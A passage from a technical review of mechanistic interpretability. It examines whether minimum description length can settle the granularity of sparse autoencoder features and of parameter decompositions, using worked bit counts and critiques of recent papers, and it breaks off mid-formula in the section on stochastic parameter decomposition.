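| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 1,035 | 1,035 | 1,035 |

Under the first assumption, the description is shortest at 49,152 latents, but all eight totals are within 8 percent of each other. Under the second, the narrowest SAE has the shortest description. Changing the assumed shape of the leftover error moves the best width from near one end of the range to the other, so we can't infer a preferred granularity from these SAEs. A proper test would retrain the SAEs, tuning each one's penalty until all eight had the same error.

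### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue for a fixed granularity in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every vector a model computes is exactly a weighted sum of at most K atoms, which are directions from a fixed list of M. They call K the description length, although it is a number of active features rather than bits.

They prove that the list is essentially unique if every combination of K atoms occurs and the strengths vary freely. No other exact dictionary, however wide, can represent every input with fewer than K active directions, and any narrower one needs at least 2K for some inputs. The proof covers only dictionaries in which no small group of directions nearly cancels out. It therefore doesn't cover the three-direction dictionary from the first toy case, where (0.6, 0.8) is a weighted sum of the other two directions.

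If the theory is right, exact descriptions take the fewest bits when the dictionary's latents match the M atoms. With more than M latents, L0 stays at K but the addresses get longer. With fewer, the extra active latents add more bits than the shorter addresses save. For example, with a million atoms and K = 32, an input takes about 860 bits, while a dictionary half as wide can need 1,660 or more. But real SAEs are lossy. If some error is acceptable, a direction midway between two atoms can replace both on some inputs, so L0 may keep falling as the dictionary grows past M.

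Their second result, the recovery principle, is that a dictionary too narrow to contain every atom still recovers the most common ones if it has the right number of active latents. Widening the dictionary adds rarer atoms. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and coins a single word for the pair. The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes a second word meaning "without the pavement". Separate words are more useful once the tree and the pavement often occur apart.

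For a dictionary of D latents, the theorem guarantees recovery of any atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the total frequency of all atoms beyond the D-th most common. This guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th atom is proportional to 1/i² and the constant is 1, a dictionary of 10,000 latents is guaranteed to recover only about 100 atoms. If the frequency is proportional to 1/i, as word frequencies roughly are, the theorem no longer guarantees that the list of recovered atoms grows in this way with dictionary size. In simulations with known atoms, SAEs recovered a much larger share than the theorem guarantees.

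### Tests on two embedding models

If the recovery principle holds, many latents of a narrow SAE should reappear in all wider ones, SAEs trained on different texts should share latents, and a wide enough SAE should have latents for both general and specific features. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector so that a computer can compare texts by meaning. For each model, they trained top-k SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the embeddings of about 90 million texts.

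For the first prediction, they counted a direction as persistent if every wider SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They also retrained three of the Gemini SAEs with a different random seed.

| Width | Gemini, persistent | Nemotron, persistent | Gemini, matched in the retrained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
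| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

These shares are much higher than we would expect if widening a dictionary simply broke up its latents. In the wider SAEs, more common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. However, the threshold is too loose to show that the granularity stays the same. A direction halfway between perpendicular directions for "pet" and "cat" has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so a combined latent in one SAE can count as a match for a pure "cat" latent in another. Comparing when latents are active gives similar shares at width 4,096, but the combined latent could pass that test too, since it is active on the same texts as the "cat" latent.

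To test the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Any two of these SAEs shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the overlap was at most 15 percent and typically about 1 percent.

Peng and colleagues' third prediction, which reverses the usual account of feature splitting, is that a general latent disappears at intermediate widths and returns at larger ones. With one latent, an SAE represents "pet" with a little "cat" and "dog" mixed in. With two, it learns "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", so no latent covers all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog". In the Gemini SAEs, the best latent for words starting with A detected 96 percent of words starting with "ab" at width 512, 24 percent at width 2,048 and 95 percent at width 131,072. Across letters,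 places and species, average detection was best at the two largest widths for both general and specific categories.

The dip disappeared when the narrower SAEs had as many active latents as the widest. In the main tests, the number of active latents rose from 32 in the narrowest SAEs to 128 in the widest. Splitting may therefore come mostly from allowing too few active latents. This could also explain the combinations in GPT-2, where L0 stayed near 43 in SAEs with 3,072 or more latents.

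This complicates a bit count because, as with colours and shapes, a flat code is shorter with combinations than with separate latents whenever the combinations meet the error tolerance. The Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents takes up to 32 × (7 + 12) = 608 bits per text, and the one with 131,072 takes up to 128 × (7 + 17) = 3,072. The wider SAE may be much more accurate, but the separate latents appeared along with a fivefold increase in bits. Because Peng and colleagues fixed the number of active latents in advance, their tests don't measure how L0 falls with width at a given error. Even if atoms exist, they may not give the shortest description at a loose tolerance.

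It is also unclear whether the results hold for the layers of a language model, which Peng and colleagues leave to future work. An embedding summarises the topic and meaning of a whole text, whereas a layer's activation represents a single token and must also encode what the model needs to predict the next one, such as grammar and position. The mathematics applies to both if activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, but it is not established that they are. The conditions were also favourable, because the training texts came from datasets that Nvidia had used to fine-tune the Nemotron model, and each embedding appeared in training more than 20 times on average.

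### Agreement between random seeds

Evidence from language-model layers is less encouraging. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

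Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent of them. Two with 131,072 latents, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents, and rose with longer training. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty agreed more than top-k SAEs, and Leask and colleagues found counterparts for 94 percent of latents when they compared GPT-2 SAEs of equal width.

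This partly fits the recovery principle, because the most frequently active latents tended to appear with every seed. The Gemini SAE with 32,768 latents matched its retrained copy on 54.5 percent of directions, not far above the Pythia result, though Peng and colleagues compared only decoder directions. So the embedding models may not be a special case. In both settings, the common latents may be stable while the rare ones vary.

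Paulo and Belrose trained nine Pythia SAEs and found that about 35 percent of each one's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Together, the nine SAEs therefore contained more than 100,000 latents found in only one SAE. Many of these rare latents had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A dictionary of 32,768 latents evidently leaves out many usable features, which a wider one could use to lower L0 further.

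Two SAEs trained from different random seeds have the same description length under Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula if their width, L0 and error match, even if most of their latents differ. Minimizing description length might therefore determine how many features to use but not which ones. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the training loss, which has many local optima.

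### Atoms that outnumber the data

In *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) use "atom" in a different sense. Their atoms must reconstruct activations accurately with only a few active at a time, and must be nearly perpendicular once the space has been rescaled to make the activations equally large in every direction. They score candidates on faithfulness, which is the share of variance that the reconstruction explains, and on stability. Stability is based on a theorem that a sum of K atoms can't also be the sum of K or fewer other atoms if no two atoms overlap by more than 1/(2K − 1), or about 0.07 for K = 8. The stability score is the largest q for which this condition still holds after discarding the least sparse inputs and the most overlapping pairs, with a share 1 − q of each discarded.

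| Units | Faithfulness | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100% | 0.5% |
| Latents of public SAEs | 48.8% | 68.2% |
| Atoms | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The high scores are weak evidence about granularity. Hu and colleagues found the atoms from the activations of about 20,000 names of people, places and things, with one activation per name at each layer. The atoms of Gemma-2-2B have index numbers above 36,000, so the dictionary has more entries than there were activations. It could therefore reach near-perfect faithfulness by storing every activation. Counting the dictionary, this description would take more bits than the raw activations. The public SAEs were also at a disadvantage because their developers had trained them on running text, not isolated names.

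Stability here concerns whether a given dictionary allows more than one decomposition, not whether another seed or width would give the same atoms. The theorem requires every pair of atoms to stay under the limit, but with 36,000 atoms, a score of 99.8 percent can leave more than a million pairs above it. Individual atoms also vary in coherence. In one early layer, one atom responds only to Shanghai and Beijing, while another responds to Beijing, a Finnish municipality, a Hindi film and a former Microsoft executive.

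The most relevant result comes from a larger experiment. Hu and colleagues varied both the number of activations and the width, and found that reconstruction was accurate only above a certain width, which rose with the amount of data. They infer that more data contain more atoms, but a lookup table would produce the same pattern. Under either explanation, the required width depends on the sample as well as on the network.

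### Features on curves and surfaces

All of these comparisons assume that features are separate directions, but some features may be continuous, like the curve orientations in the vision network mentioned earlier. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) study what SAEs do with such a feature, whose values form a curve or surface called a manifold. They trained SAEs on points from a circle. With four latents, an SAE can point one along each half-axis and combine them. With 8 or 24, the latents tiled the circle, each responding to its own arc, and the training loss kept falling slowly as the arcs got shorter.

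Suppose each point on the circle is described by exactly one active tile, whose strength takes 7 bits. Keeping the average squared error below 1 percent requires 19 tiles, so each point takes 7 + log₂ 19 ≈ 11.2 bits. Keeping it below 0.1 percent requires 58 tiles and 12.9 bits per point. Four latents along the half-axes take 2 × (7 + 2) = 18 bits, because two are active for almost every point. Tiling therefore shortens the description. The best number of tiles is the minimum that meets the error tolerance, since extra tiles only add to the bits needed to identify the active one, so this number is set by the tolerance and not by the circle.

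Halving the spacing between tiles takes twice as many tiles on a curve and 64 times as many on a six-dimensional surface. If a layer contains many high-dimensional surfaces, L0 can keep falling slowly over a very wide range of widths, and reaching the minimum may take a far larger dictionary than researchers can train.

Michaud and colleagues were more concerned that latents tiling a manifold would leave too few for other features. In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold represented by n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features an SAE finds grows in proportion to its width. If β is smaller, common manifolds take up a growing share of the latents. In a simulation with α = 0.5 where the most common feature was the only manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million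 features.

They could not establish which case applies to real models. For hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, they measured a β of about 0.05, low enough to cause trouble. They estimated α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often the latents of two Gemma SAEs were active, but this estimate doesn't follow from their formula, which sets the slope equal to −(1 + α). The slopes they measured were −0.57 and −0.74, which would make α negative.

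Their best evidence against the problem is that tiling stopped when the feature's intensity varied, as it does in some real models. The SAEs then used about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along an axis, and gained almost nothing from more. The encoder, rather than code length, may explain this. A tile's activation strength could encode the intensity, so tiling would still save bits. But the SAEs in these tests switch each latent on at a fixed threshold, and a strong input can pass the thresholds of many neighbouring tiles at once. A top-k SAE keeps only the strongest latents, so it might continue tiling where these SAEs stopped.

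Tiling should leave many latents with nearly identical directions. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Michaud and colleagues found only 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97, and in the one they examined more closely, those neighbours never activated. A vision model had many more close pairs, though some may be plain duplicates. The Gemma result is evidence against very fine tiling in that layer, but not against coarse tiling, because even 19 evenly spaced tiles on a circle have neighbours with a cosine of about 0.95, below the 0.97 cutoff.

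Language may sometimes determine how finely a dictionary divides a continuum. Peng and colleagues embedded the 366 dates of the year and picked out twelve month-related latents in their widest Gemini SAE. The strengths of these twelve latents were enough to reproduce the curve that the dates form in the full embedding. They chose the latents by inspection, so the SAE may also contain finer ones, but the division into months is already present in the texts.

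## How much of the answer depends on the code, the precision and the tolerated error?

The shortest description of a feature that varies around a circle used as many latents as the researcher's error tolerance required. The result also depends on the researcher's choices about how the sender encodes the latents, how precisely to send their values, and what counts as error.

### Separate and joint codes

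Apart from the nested codes, the bit counts for SAEs have assumed that the sender encodes each latent separately. A more efficient sender would use fewer bits for a latent when another active latent makes it likely. At best, the sender encodes all latents jointly, and the number of bits needed is their joint entropy, which is the same for every lossless dictionary. The three dictionaries for correlated causes would then all take 0.68 bits per input, so the number of bits for the latents' values would no longer be a reason to prefer any of them.

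The earlier results on splitting and absorption therefore depend on coding each latent separately. For example, adding a latent for "A and B" shortened the description when the two features often occurred together. A joint code saves those bits without the extra latent, because the sender can assign B a higher probability whenever A is active.

If the sender can also exploit dependence between tokens, the description of GPT-2's activations becomes very short and explains nothing. The network computes its activations from the text, so a receiver who has the network needs only the text. Each token takes at most log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits. The network's roughly 124 million parameters, at 16 bits each, add about 2 bits per token when spread over a billion tokens. The total is under 18 bits per token, compared with 1,405 for the SAE. The receiver can also compute the latents of any SAE from the activations.

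This objection is weaker for real SAEs because they are lossy. Two dictionaries with the same error can discard different details, so their joint entropies can differ. Neither entropy can be lower than Shannon's rate-distortion function, the fewest bits of information about the activation that any reconstruction within the tolerated error must carry.

The sender also has to describe the joint code. The 25,000 latents of the GPT-2 SAE form about 312 million pairs, and storing one 7-bit number per pair takes 2.2 billion bits, about 16 times as many as the decoder. A dictionary whose latents depend on each other in a few simple ways would need far fewer bits. A two-part code that included these bits could still rank dictionaries, but by how simple their dependencies are rather than how few they have.

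### Independent additivity

Ayonrinde and colleagues justify separate coding by independent additivity. They call an explanation e independently additive if

e(z₁ + … + z_D) ≈ e(z₁) + … + e(z_D)

where zᵢ contains only the value of latent i. Adding verbal explanations means joining them, as when "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" make "the big blue bouncy ball". Their argument starts from the limits of human memory. Nobody can keep track of 312 million pairs of latents, let alone larger groups, so a person has to be able to understand each latent without checking the others. If the explanation of the whole is the sum of the explanations of its parts, they argue, its length is also the sum of theirs.

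The step from explanations to code lengths is doubtful. Additivity restricts how the decoder combines latents, but it doesn't restrict how often they occur together. "Rain" and "umbrella" are easy to understand separately even though one makes the other more likely, and a code that uses this correlation doesn't change what either means. Ayonrinde and colleagues themselves allow one kind of dependence, since their trees encode a child only when its parent is active.

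Independent additivity is also easy to satisfy. Ayonrinde and colleagues describe dense neural activations as too entangled to interpret, yet in their GPT-2 comparison they say that sending the raw activations satisfies it. This is formally true, because a list of neuron values is a sum of single values. An additive decoder therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand its parts.

Some meanings can't be built by adding simpler ones. *PolySAE* (2026) gives the example of "Starbucks". An SAE can give the company its own latent, which hides how the name is composed, or combine latents for "star" and "coffee", which doesn't distinguish the company from a text that mentions both. PolySAE adds interactions between latents to the decoder, so a person can no longer read each latent entirely on its own. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of a wider problem. Sets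 of active latents combined as expected on synthetic inputs, but when the researchers changed the meaning of natural texts in controlled ways, the changes in the active set did not match the changes in meaning.

Lossless dictionaries differ in their separate bit count only through total correlation, so the count measures how independent their latents are. For lossy dictionaries, the count also falls when the SAE discards details that take many bits to encode. Someone who expects a network's real features to be correlated has little reason to prefer the dictionary with the most independent latents.

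### Changing the language

A more general code might seem to avoid the problem. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(s), is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. It depends on the programming language, but only to a limited extent. The invariance theorem states that for any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every string s,

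|K_A(s) − K_B(s)| ≤ c

We can show this by putting an interpreter for A, written in B, in front of the shortest program in A. The result is a program in B that prints the same string. The interpreter's length does not depend on the string, and the construction also works in the other direction.

Suppose c is a million bits and one dictionary's description is 3 bits per token shorter than another's in language A. Switching to language B could lengthen the shorter description by up to a million bits and shorten the longer one by as much. The order could therefore reverse if the total gap is below 2 million bits, which means fewer than about 670,000 tokens. With a billion tokens, the gap is 3 billion bits, too large for the switch to reverse the order. Grünwald warns that the theorem is of little use for small samples, where the chosen hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of the language's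 syntax.

SAE codes are not general-purpose languages, so one code may be unable to imitate another, and the difference in their description lengths can recur with every token instead of becoming negligible in a large sample. For the GPT-2 SAE, sending the active latents in a particular order adds about 290 bits per token. A general-purpose language would remove this difference, but it would also allow a program that computes the activations by running GPT-2 on the text, which would make the choice of dictionary almost irrelevant. In addition, no algorithm can compute K(s), the length of the shortest program that outputs s, for every string s.

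*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves a similar theorem for two-part codes. Some of them are universal, meaning that their shortest description of any data set is at most a constant longer than the shortest one under any other two-part code. The codes researchers use for SAEs are much more restricted, so this guarantee doesn't cover them.

Grünwald answers the charge that MDL is arbitrary by pointing to refined MDL, a later version of the theory. It replaces the two-part code with a specific one-part code for a whole family of hypotheses, chosen to perform as well as possible in the worst case. But its standard form covers only families that meet certain regularity conditions, and Ayonrinde and colleagues use the older two-part version. Grünwald also says that practical MDL has to use restricted codes, and that knowledge of the subject can guide the restriction.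 Coding features separately is one such restriction, and it builds in the assumption that features should be nearly independent.

### Tolerance and precision

Suppose each activation represents one of 16 animal species, in four groups of four. Its direction is the sum of a part shared by the group, which has 90 percent of the squared length, and a part specific to the species, which has the other 10 percent. All these parts are perpendicular, and the activation's strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A coarse dictionary has one latent per group, pointing in the group's average direction, and a fine dictionary has one latent per species. Identifying the active latent takes 2 bits with the coarse dictionary and 4 with the fine one. The table gives the total bits and the squared error, as a share of the activations' mean square, when the sender rounds the strength to different precisions.

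| Bits for strength | Coarse: total bits | Coarse: error | Fine: total bits | Fine: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 30.6% | 4 | 25.0% |
| 1 | 3 | 13.3% | 5 | 6.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 8.9% | 6 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 5 | 7.9% | 7 | 0.4% |

Plotting error against total bits gives a rate-distortion curve for each dictionary, and the two curves cross. The coarse dictionary is more accurate at 4 bits, and the fine one is more accurate at 5. If the tolerated error is 10 percent, the shortest description uses the coarse dictionary and takes 4 bits. If the tolerated error is 7 percent, the shortest description uses the fine dictionary and takes 5 bits, because the coarse dictionary's error never falls below 7.5 percent.

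Precision can also reverse the choice of dictionary. If the researcher fixes the strengths at 1 bit, the coarse dictionary exceeds the 10 percent error tolerance and only the fine one stays within it. Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this by fitting the precision to the tolerance. However, they use the same precision for all latents, although a latent that is either on or off needs less precision than one whose strength matters.

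In the description-length formula, lower precision tends to favour narrower dictionaries because addresses make up a larger share of the bits. For a dictionary of 25,000 latents, the elasticity needed for widening to reduce the total number of bits rises from 0.067 to 0.082 when strengths are sent at 3 bits instead of 7.

A reader of the online version asked whether the curves of real SAEs cross, since otherwise one SAE would be better at every tolerance. Ayonrinde and colleagues replied that they expected crossings when all strengths have the same precision, but had not tested this rigorously. They would rather find a single SAE with the right properties, perhaps a hierarchical one, than keep several for different levels of detail.

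The curve may not indicate a natural tolerance. In the model of Mencattini and colleagues, if each latent represents a single concept, L0 plus the squared error always equals the average number of concepts present. Dropping a concept that is present on 10 percent of inputs lowers L0 by 0.1 and raises the error by 0.1. All such dictionaries therefore lie on a straight line, which has no bend to show when to stop dropping concepts.

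Small changes in the allowed number of active latents can also alter the features. In a toy model from *Sparse but Wrong* with five features, two of them active on average, an L0 of 1.8 was low enough for four latents to mix in a component of a correlated fifth feature. The sign of that component matched the sign of the correlation.

### Squared error or the model's own loss

Squared error treats all parts of an activation alike, whether or not later layers use them. If the later layers in the animal example use only the group, the coarse dictionary loses nothing that affects the output, even though its squared error is at least 7.5 percent. If the next word depends on the species, the same dictionary may ruin the prediction. The appropriate granularity differs between the two cases, even though the activations and squared errors are identical.

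*Superposition as Lossy Compression* assigns the two kinds of error to two nested compression problems. A layer compresses its input, with error measured as lost performance on the task. An SAE then compresses the layer's activations, with error measured as squared distance. The SAE can use bits to encode details of the activations that don't matter for the task.

The alternative is to train the SAE on its effect on the model's output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replaced a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and trained the SAE to keep the model's predictions the same. They measured the change in predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of extra bits used when a code built for the altered predictions encodes outcomes drawn from the original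 ones. Their SAEs preserved more of the model's performance than ordinary SAEs did, with fewer latents in total (D) and fewer active at once (L0), and were no harder to interpret. Because D and L0 were both lower, the description-length formula gives a shorter description at equal precision.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also accept the change in the model's average loss as a measure of error. This is a weaker test than the divergence, because better predictions on some tokens can cancel worse ones on others. Even with the divergence, the errors that a given tolerance allows depend on the sample. A dictionary can leave out a feature that matters only in rare texts and still pass, because that feature has little effect on the average.

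### Two codes for one activation

Even with a fixed dictionary, the same activation can have several codes. Suppose the dictionary contains d₁, d₂ and d₃ = d₂ − αd₁, where α > 0. The activation d₁ + d₂ then has two exact codes, one with a strength of 1 on both d₁ and d₂, and the other with a strength of 1 + α on d₁ and 1 on d₃. Both have an L0 of 2 and no error, so the usual criteria don't distinguish between them, even though the two codes lead to different explanations. Ayonrinde calls this the choosing problem.

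Sparsity is supposed to prevent such ties. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) explains that without it, one could apply any invertible transformation to the latents, undo it in the dictionary, and fit the data equally well. But sparsity doesn't always suffice. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* finds that even exact reconstruction with the correct dictionary doesn't guarantee the correct latent values. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* changes the SAE's design and training so that separate training runs agree more often.

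Ayonrinde proposes breaking the tie by description length. If α is 3, the second code uses a strength of 4 on d₁, and if that latent is rarely so active, the value has a high surprisal. Under the exponential code from the discussion of image patches, with θ = 1, each unit of strength adds 1.44 bits. If d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular and d₃ is shortened to length one, which raises its strength to about 3.16, the second code takes about 7.4 bits more than the first.

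With this exponential code, the tie-break chooses the smaller sum of strengths, as the ordinary SAE penalty does. Ayonrinde objects to adding such a penalty because there is no reason to prefer it to, say, the sum of squares. Description length improves on this by basing the code on the measured distribution of strengths. But that distribution depends on how the encoder already represents inputs. If an encoder regularly chose d₁ and d₃, strengths of 4 would be common on d₁ and so take fewer bits to send. The two encoders' description lengths can be compared over a whole sample, but they may still be equal.

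The example from a real SAE doesn't show that the tie-break helps. In a public SAE with about 16,000 latents for layer 16 of Google's Gemma 2, three directions approximately satisfy the relation with α = 0.01. The automatically generated labels for d₁ and d₂ refer only to symbols, while the label for d₃ refers to expressing inability. Under the exponential code, the two descriptions differ by about 0.014 bits. At 7-bit precision, strengths of 1 and 1.01 would usually round to the same value, and the difference would vanish. The addresses could differ more in length if one latent is much more common than the other, but being more common doesn't make a latent better labelled.

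With such a small α, the choice of d₁ hardly matters. If d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between d₂ and d₃ is 0.99995, so they are nearly the same direction under two different labels. The latents may respond to different texts, or at least one label may be wrong. Counting bits would not help to decide between these explanations, but the texts that activate each latent would.

### Comparisons under a stated code

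Researchers can still agree on a convention. If they state the code, precision, error measure, tolerance and data, anyone with the same SAEs can reproduce their bit counts. They can also check whether a ranking stays the same under a different convention.

For the eight GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues, the best width depends much more on how one accounts for the leftover error than on whether the code records the order of the active latents or how precisely it sends their strengths. The best width changed completely with the assumed shape of the error. Ignoring the order lowers the totals by roughly 130 to 180 bits but leaves the best width unchanged under either assumption. Sending strengths at 5 bits instead of 7 also leaves it unchanged, provided the extra rounding error is negligible.

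## What changes when the computation is described instead of the activations?

Parameter decomposition applies the minimum description length principle to a network's computation instead of its activations. It splits the trained parameters into components and searches for a set where a few simple components account for the output on each input. This might also determine how fine-grained the components should be, because they must add up to one fixed set of parameters, whereas a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can grow without limit.

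### Parameters as a sum of components

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector, and each parameter component is a vector of the same length. The components should have three properties:

- They are faithful, meaning that they sum to the trained parameters.
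- They are minimal, meaning that a few of them suffice to reproduce the network's output on any one input.
- They are simple, meaning that each has a low rank and spans few layers.

A rank-one matrix measures how much of one direction its input contains and outputs a proportional amount of another direction. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. A component can include several rank-one matrices across different layers, but each one adds to its total rank. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights for this fact may be scattered across many neurons and layers, but together they form one vector. Removing that vector should change the output only when the network uses the fact.

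### The number of bits per input

Suppose first that each of C components is a single rank-one matrix. For every input, the sender reports each component's attribution, an estimate of how much the component affects the output, to α bits of precision. If the sender lists only the active components, each takes α + log₂ C bits, as in the formula for SAEs.

Now suppose that two rank-one matrices are always active together. As separate components they take 2α + 2 log₂ C bits. As one component of rank two they share an address and take 2α + log₂ C bits. In general, the number of bits for an input is

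(number of active components) × log₂ C + (total rank of active components) × α

The first term measures minimality and the second measures simplicity. With 1,000 components and α = 7, an input that uses three components of rank one and one of rank two takes about 4 × 10 + 5 × 7 = 75 bits to describe.

The formula also determines when two components should merge. Take two rank-one components that are active equally often, and let s be the share of one's active inputs on which the other is active too. The merged component has to be active whenever either part is, so merging shortens the description only if

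α < s / (1 − s) × ½ log₂ C

With 10,000 components, they should merge once s exceeds 13 percent if α is 1, 51 percent if α is 7, and 88 percent if α is 50. Braun and colleagues therefore describe α as controlling the resolution of the decomposition. When α is zero, everything merges into the original network, and when it is very high, only rank-one components remain. The formula doesn't determine the granularity until someone chooses α.

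A reader of the paper objected to the second term, arguing that a receiver who wants to know which components are active needs at most one number for each, whatever its rank. One of the researchers replied that they meant to send the attribution of every rank-one piece separately, but conceded that this part of the argument was unsatisfying. A receiver who only wants to run the network with fewer components doesn't need the separate attributions. Someone studying how effects pass through the network might want them, but the reply didn't settle this. The objection matters because without the second term, the shortest description is always the undivided network.

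### From the formula to a training procedure

APD minimises three losses by gradient descent. The first is the squared distance between the trained parameters and the sum of the components. The second is the difference between the network's output and its output when run with only the k components that have the largest attributions, which APD estimates from gradients. The third is a proxy for the rank of the active components. It is the sum of their singular values, which are the strengths of each component's rank-one pieces, after each value is raised to a power below one.

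This procedure no longer includes the address length log₂ C. Training also no longer minimises the number of active components, because the researcher sets its average through k.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three kinds of toy network whose mechanisms they knew. The first kind squeezes sparse inputs through a narrow layer and then reconstructs them. One version passes 40 inputs through 10 dimensions. Each input uses its own column of the weight matrix, so the 40 columns are the natural mechanisms, even though the matrix has rank at most 10. APD's components had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with the true columns but were about 6.5 percent too short. In a smaller version with five inputs and two dimensions, they were about 11 percent too short, and training often failed.

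The second network has 50 neurons and approximates 100 functions, one per input, each of which doubles its input if positive and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With 130 components available, APD found one for each function. Removing half of the components usually changed the output little if the relevant ones stayed and a lot if they didn't. However, some components also helped compute a second function, and some functions needed more than one component.

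The third network splits the 50 neurons between two layers, so a single function can depend on both. APD, now with 200 components, again found matches that spanned both layers, but more of them covered two functions.

These results show that components can span layers and outnumber neurons. They are weaker evidence that APD finds the right number of components by itself, because the researchers tuned the settings extensively and chose the average number of active components (1.28) knowing that one input was active on average.

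### Cats, cars and linear maps

Braun and colleagues define features as "properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms". This definition allows features that people can't understand and features with several dimensions. They argue that it excludes artificial features such as "cat or car". A component that handles both cats and cars isn't simple, because it needs the machinery for both, and isn't minimal, because it is active more often than a component for either one.

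The bit formula supports only the first half of this argument. Suppose cats and cars each appear on 1 percent of inputs and never together. Two separate components would each be active on 1 percent of inputs, and a combined one on 2 percent. The average number of active components per input is 0.02 in both cases, so minimality doesn't favour either. The combined component takes more bits only because it has rank two, which adds α bits each time it is active.

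Even this difference disappears if the cat and car matrices write to the same output direction or read from the same input direction, because their sum still has rank one. The combined component takes no more bits than the separate ones, so "cat or car" qualifies as a feature. Later experiments with language models suggest that this happens in practice. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of rank-one components that took part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along the component's reading direction and the other when it pointed the opposite way.

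The second argument concerns feature splitting. Suppose a layer applies a linear map to activations that vary in d dimensions. A transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input, can keep adding latents for ever narrower groups of activations. According to Braun and colleagues, APD would instead learn a single component of rank d, because if it added more, the components would no longer sum to the trained weights.

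Requiring the components to sum to the original map doesn't guarantee this by itself. Suppose the map copies a two-dimensional activation unchanged. We can split it into 64 rank-one matrices that each copy one direction, with the directions spaced evenly over 180 degrees. Any activation lies within 1.4 degrees of one of these directions, so a single matrix reproduces it almost exactly. In a network with 10,000 components and α = 7, each input then takes about 20 bits, compared with 27 for one rank-two component. The 64 matrices add up to 32 times the original map, but adding a component equal to −31 times the map corrects the sum. If this extra component never has to be active, the split decomposition is faithful and has the shorter description.

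### Removing components in any combination

Braun and colleagues describe a general form of this trick, which uses many expert networks, each good at one kind of input and unrelated to the network under study. Each component consists of one expert's parameters plus an equal share of the difference between the trained parameters and the experts' sum. The components then add up to the trained parameters and, by their account, a single one is enough for each input, but they explain nothing about how the original network works. In the extreme version that Bushnaq and colleagues give, every training input has its own invented component, and one more component makes up the difference between their sum and the trained parameters. This is a parameter version of the lookup table from the discussion of SAEs.

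The proposed remedy is a stricter definition of an unused component. The output must stay the same when all unused components are removed, and also when any combination of them is present at any strength between zero and full. The 64-direction example does not meet this definition, because removing only the correction and leaving the other components in place makes the output 32 times too large.

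In a linear layer, the stricter definition requires every unused component to contribute nothing to the output on its own, because we could keep that component and remove all the other unused ones. Of the 63 copying matrices that an input supposedly doesn't need, only one at a right angle to the input can meet this requirement. If the activations fill the plane, almost every component that acts on the plane is therefore active on almost every input, and the shortest description is a single rank-two component. The same argument works in d dimensions. APD approximates the test through its attributions, which would be large for the correction.

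So the claim about linear maps is correct under the stricter definition, but how a network decomposes depends on the inputs as well as the weights. If each activation lay along just one of the two axes, the same matrix would split into two rank-one components at 20 bits per input. The toy network with 40 inputs splits into columns for the same reason.

### Random and adversarial removal

APD has practical problems too. Each of its components takes up as much memory as the whole network, it gives the right answer only for a narrow range of settings, and its gradient-based estimates of how much a component matters can be wrong. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) proposed a successor, SPD, that avoids these problems by directly testing what happens when components are removed.

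SPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents, which can outnumber the matrix's rows and columns. For each input, small trained networks predict the causal importance g of every subcomponent, a number between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

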